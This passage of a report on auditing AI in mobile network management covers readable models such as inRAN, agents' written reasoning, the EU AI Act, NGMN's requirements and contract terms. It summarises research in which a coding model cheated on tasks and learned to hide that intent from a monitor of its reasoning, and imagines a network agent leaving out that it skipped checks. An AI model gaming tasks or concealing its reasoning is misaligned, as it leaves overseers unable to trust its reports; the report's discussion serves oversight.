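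How much the vendor must reveal depends on who runs the audit. The first two steps can take place at the vendor's site before delivery, and the operator needs only the report. The third requires software in the operator's network that continuously reads the activations, which many vendors would probably regard as access to the model itself.

### The model itself, and models that engineers can read

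An operator with full access to the model could run any test on any version and use methods that trace an output back through a neural network, although the numbers inside the model would still be hard to interpret. Much of the benefit of full access comes from unlimited testing, which a vendor could allow by supplying a copy that the operator can query but not inspect.

A model can also be readable from the start. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom work for Nokia Bell Labs, designed inRAN this way. It gives one service as few blocks of radio capacity as possible while keeping the service's response time below 500 milliseconds at least 70% of the time. Ten small models, called Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, predict the response time, and software can write each one out as a formula. A separate search then uses their combined prediction to pick the number of blocks.

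The researchers tested it over the air with one base station and one connected device, which sent images to a server for analysis. The figures are the share of decision rounds in which each method met the requirement.

| Method | 300 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| inRAN | 92.67% | 95.80% |
| A table of earlier measurements | 77.33% | 85.50% |
| AdaSlicing, an earlier learning method | 55.67% | 64.15% |

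A readable model can therefore perform well, at least on a small task. AdaSlicing probably did worse largely because it wasn't designed around a requirement of this kind, so the results don't rule out a loss of performance from readability. inRAN is also slow, taking 25 seconds on average to make a decision, including 21 seconds of retraining. That is fast enough for a load balancer that acts every 15 minutes, but far too slow for O-RAN's faster controller. The researchers expect graphics processors to reduce the time to a few seconds.

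The one printed formula shows how reading a model can help. The number of blocks appears in it once, multiplied by −0.4535, so each additional block lowers the predicted response time by the same amount. An engineer might object that the first extra blocks usually help more than later ones, and ask whether the formula is reliable at the extremes. An engineer who could see only a hidden function's outputs would need to do a lot of testing before this question came up.

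But this model was an easy one to make readable because it had only two inputs, the number of blocks and a limit on how densely the network packs data into the signal. The tested ranges contain 1,456 whole-number combinations, so an operator could query a hidden function on all of them and plot the results on one chart. A load balancer with ten inputs would need much longer formulas. inRAN also averages ten formulas and retrains them in every round, so an engineer investigating last night's decision would have to find the ten in use at the time. The researchers did not test whether engineers understood the formulas.

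Readable models are risky for vendors because a formula short enough to read is easy to copy. They suit operators that write their own functions, or vendors that compete on something other than the algorithm, such as support or data.

### Agents that state their reasons

Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can read it without any special method. An agent might write that it checked all of A's neighbours, found room only in B, and therefore proposes a CIO of 6 dB. However, the text may leave out what the agent did.

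*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) describes a model trained on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The researchers penalised the model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation pressure, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. The researchers recommended against applying such pressure to a model's written reasoning.

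The same could happen to a network agent. Suppose an agent that should check every neighbour checks only B and writes "I did not check C". If training penalises that sentence, the agent may learn to leave it out instead of checking C. The experiments used coding tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for network agents. Still, an operator should ask the vendor whether training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, and should avoid rewarding or penalising it when rating an agent's proposals.

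The operator can also compare the text with a record that the agent doesn't write. If the management system logs every counter the agent reads, an engineer can see whether the agent read C's load.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act could force some of these disclosures, but probably not for load balancing. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires the provider to build in logging, supply instructions for use and make human oversight possible. Companies that use such systems also have duties, including retaining the logs they control.

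AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. They exclude systems that improve service quality and operations, such as those for network optimisation. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds the prediction of network load to the excluded uses. Under this reading, neither the load balancer's forecasting nor its decision-making would be subject to the duties for high-risk AI.

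The draft examples classify systems by their intended purpose. A load balancer intended to even out traffic would therefore seem to fall outside the category, even if a bad cell individual offset (CIO) could cause emergency calls to drop. A system that an operator installs specifically to protect emergency calls might fall within it, and the operator would need legal advice.

The duties also will not apply for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the group that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation. The amendment also narrowed the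 definition of "safety component", so ordinary network automation is less likely to qualify.

### What operators ask for, and what contracts can add

In August 2026 NGMN, an alliance led by mobile operators, published its requirements for AI agents. According to NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), operators will adopt Level 4 automation only if they can trust the AI as much as a skilled human operator and are confident in its security. Among other things, it asks for:

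- logs and traces detailed enough for engineers to examine a decision afterwards
- explanations of why an agent took a particular action
- up-to-date descriptions of each agent's role, version and the conditions in which it may act
- sandbox tests before an agent joins others in the network
- a kill switch that shuts an agent down in an orderly way and saves its logs

NGMN wants vendors to provide verifiable evidence of how agents behave, but it doesn't ask for the models. It expects vendors to keep competing on models and optimisation algorithms while sharing interfaces and trust mechanisms. Vendors can therefore meet its demands while keeping their functions hidden, and most of the demands correspond to documentation and explanations of single outputs. The demands are easier to agree with than to enforce, because NGMN doesn't write standards. Its list doesn't specify how accurate explanations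 must be or who should check them.

NGMN found gaps in existing standards for auditing and explaining agents' decisions. It credits TM Forum with more progress than most, including work on introducing agents, testing them in sandboxes, handling drift and new staff roles. But it found that neither TM Forum's security guide nor other current standards fully covered safeguards such as runtime oversight and kill switches. Certification is also unsettled, partly because an agent that keeps learning may later fail a test it once passed.

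Operators' representatives also accept that some uncertainty will remain. According to Infocom, Laurent Leboucher, NGMN's chairman and Orange's chief technology officer, said operators would need to take controlled risks as part of learning.

With an optional explainability clause and a law that probably doesn't apply, the purchase contract is the operator's main means of obtaining disclosure. Large operators have more bargaining power than small ones, though several small operators could ask for the same terms. For the load balancer, a contract could require:

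- a list of inputs, with counts of training examples for important combinations
- a confidence score tied to an event that the operator can measure
- an explanation of every CIO change above 3 dB, and a minimum pass rate in the test with altered inputs
- a sealed test copy of each version for as long as that version is in service
- an inspection by an auditor acceptable to both sides after a serious failure

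The contract should apply these terms to every update. If the vendor retrains the load balancer in October and adds the number of phones as an input, engineers using a list of inputs from March would look for the cause of a failure in the wrong place.
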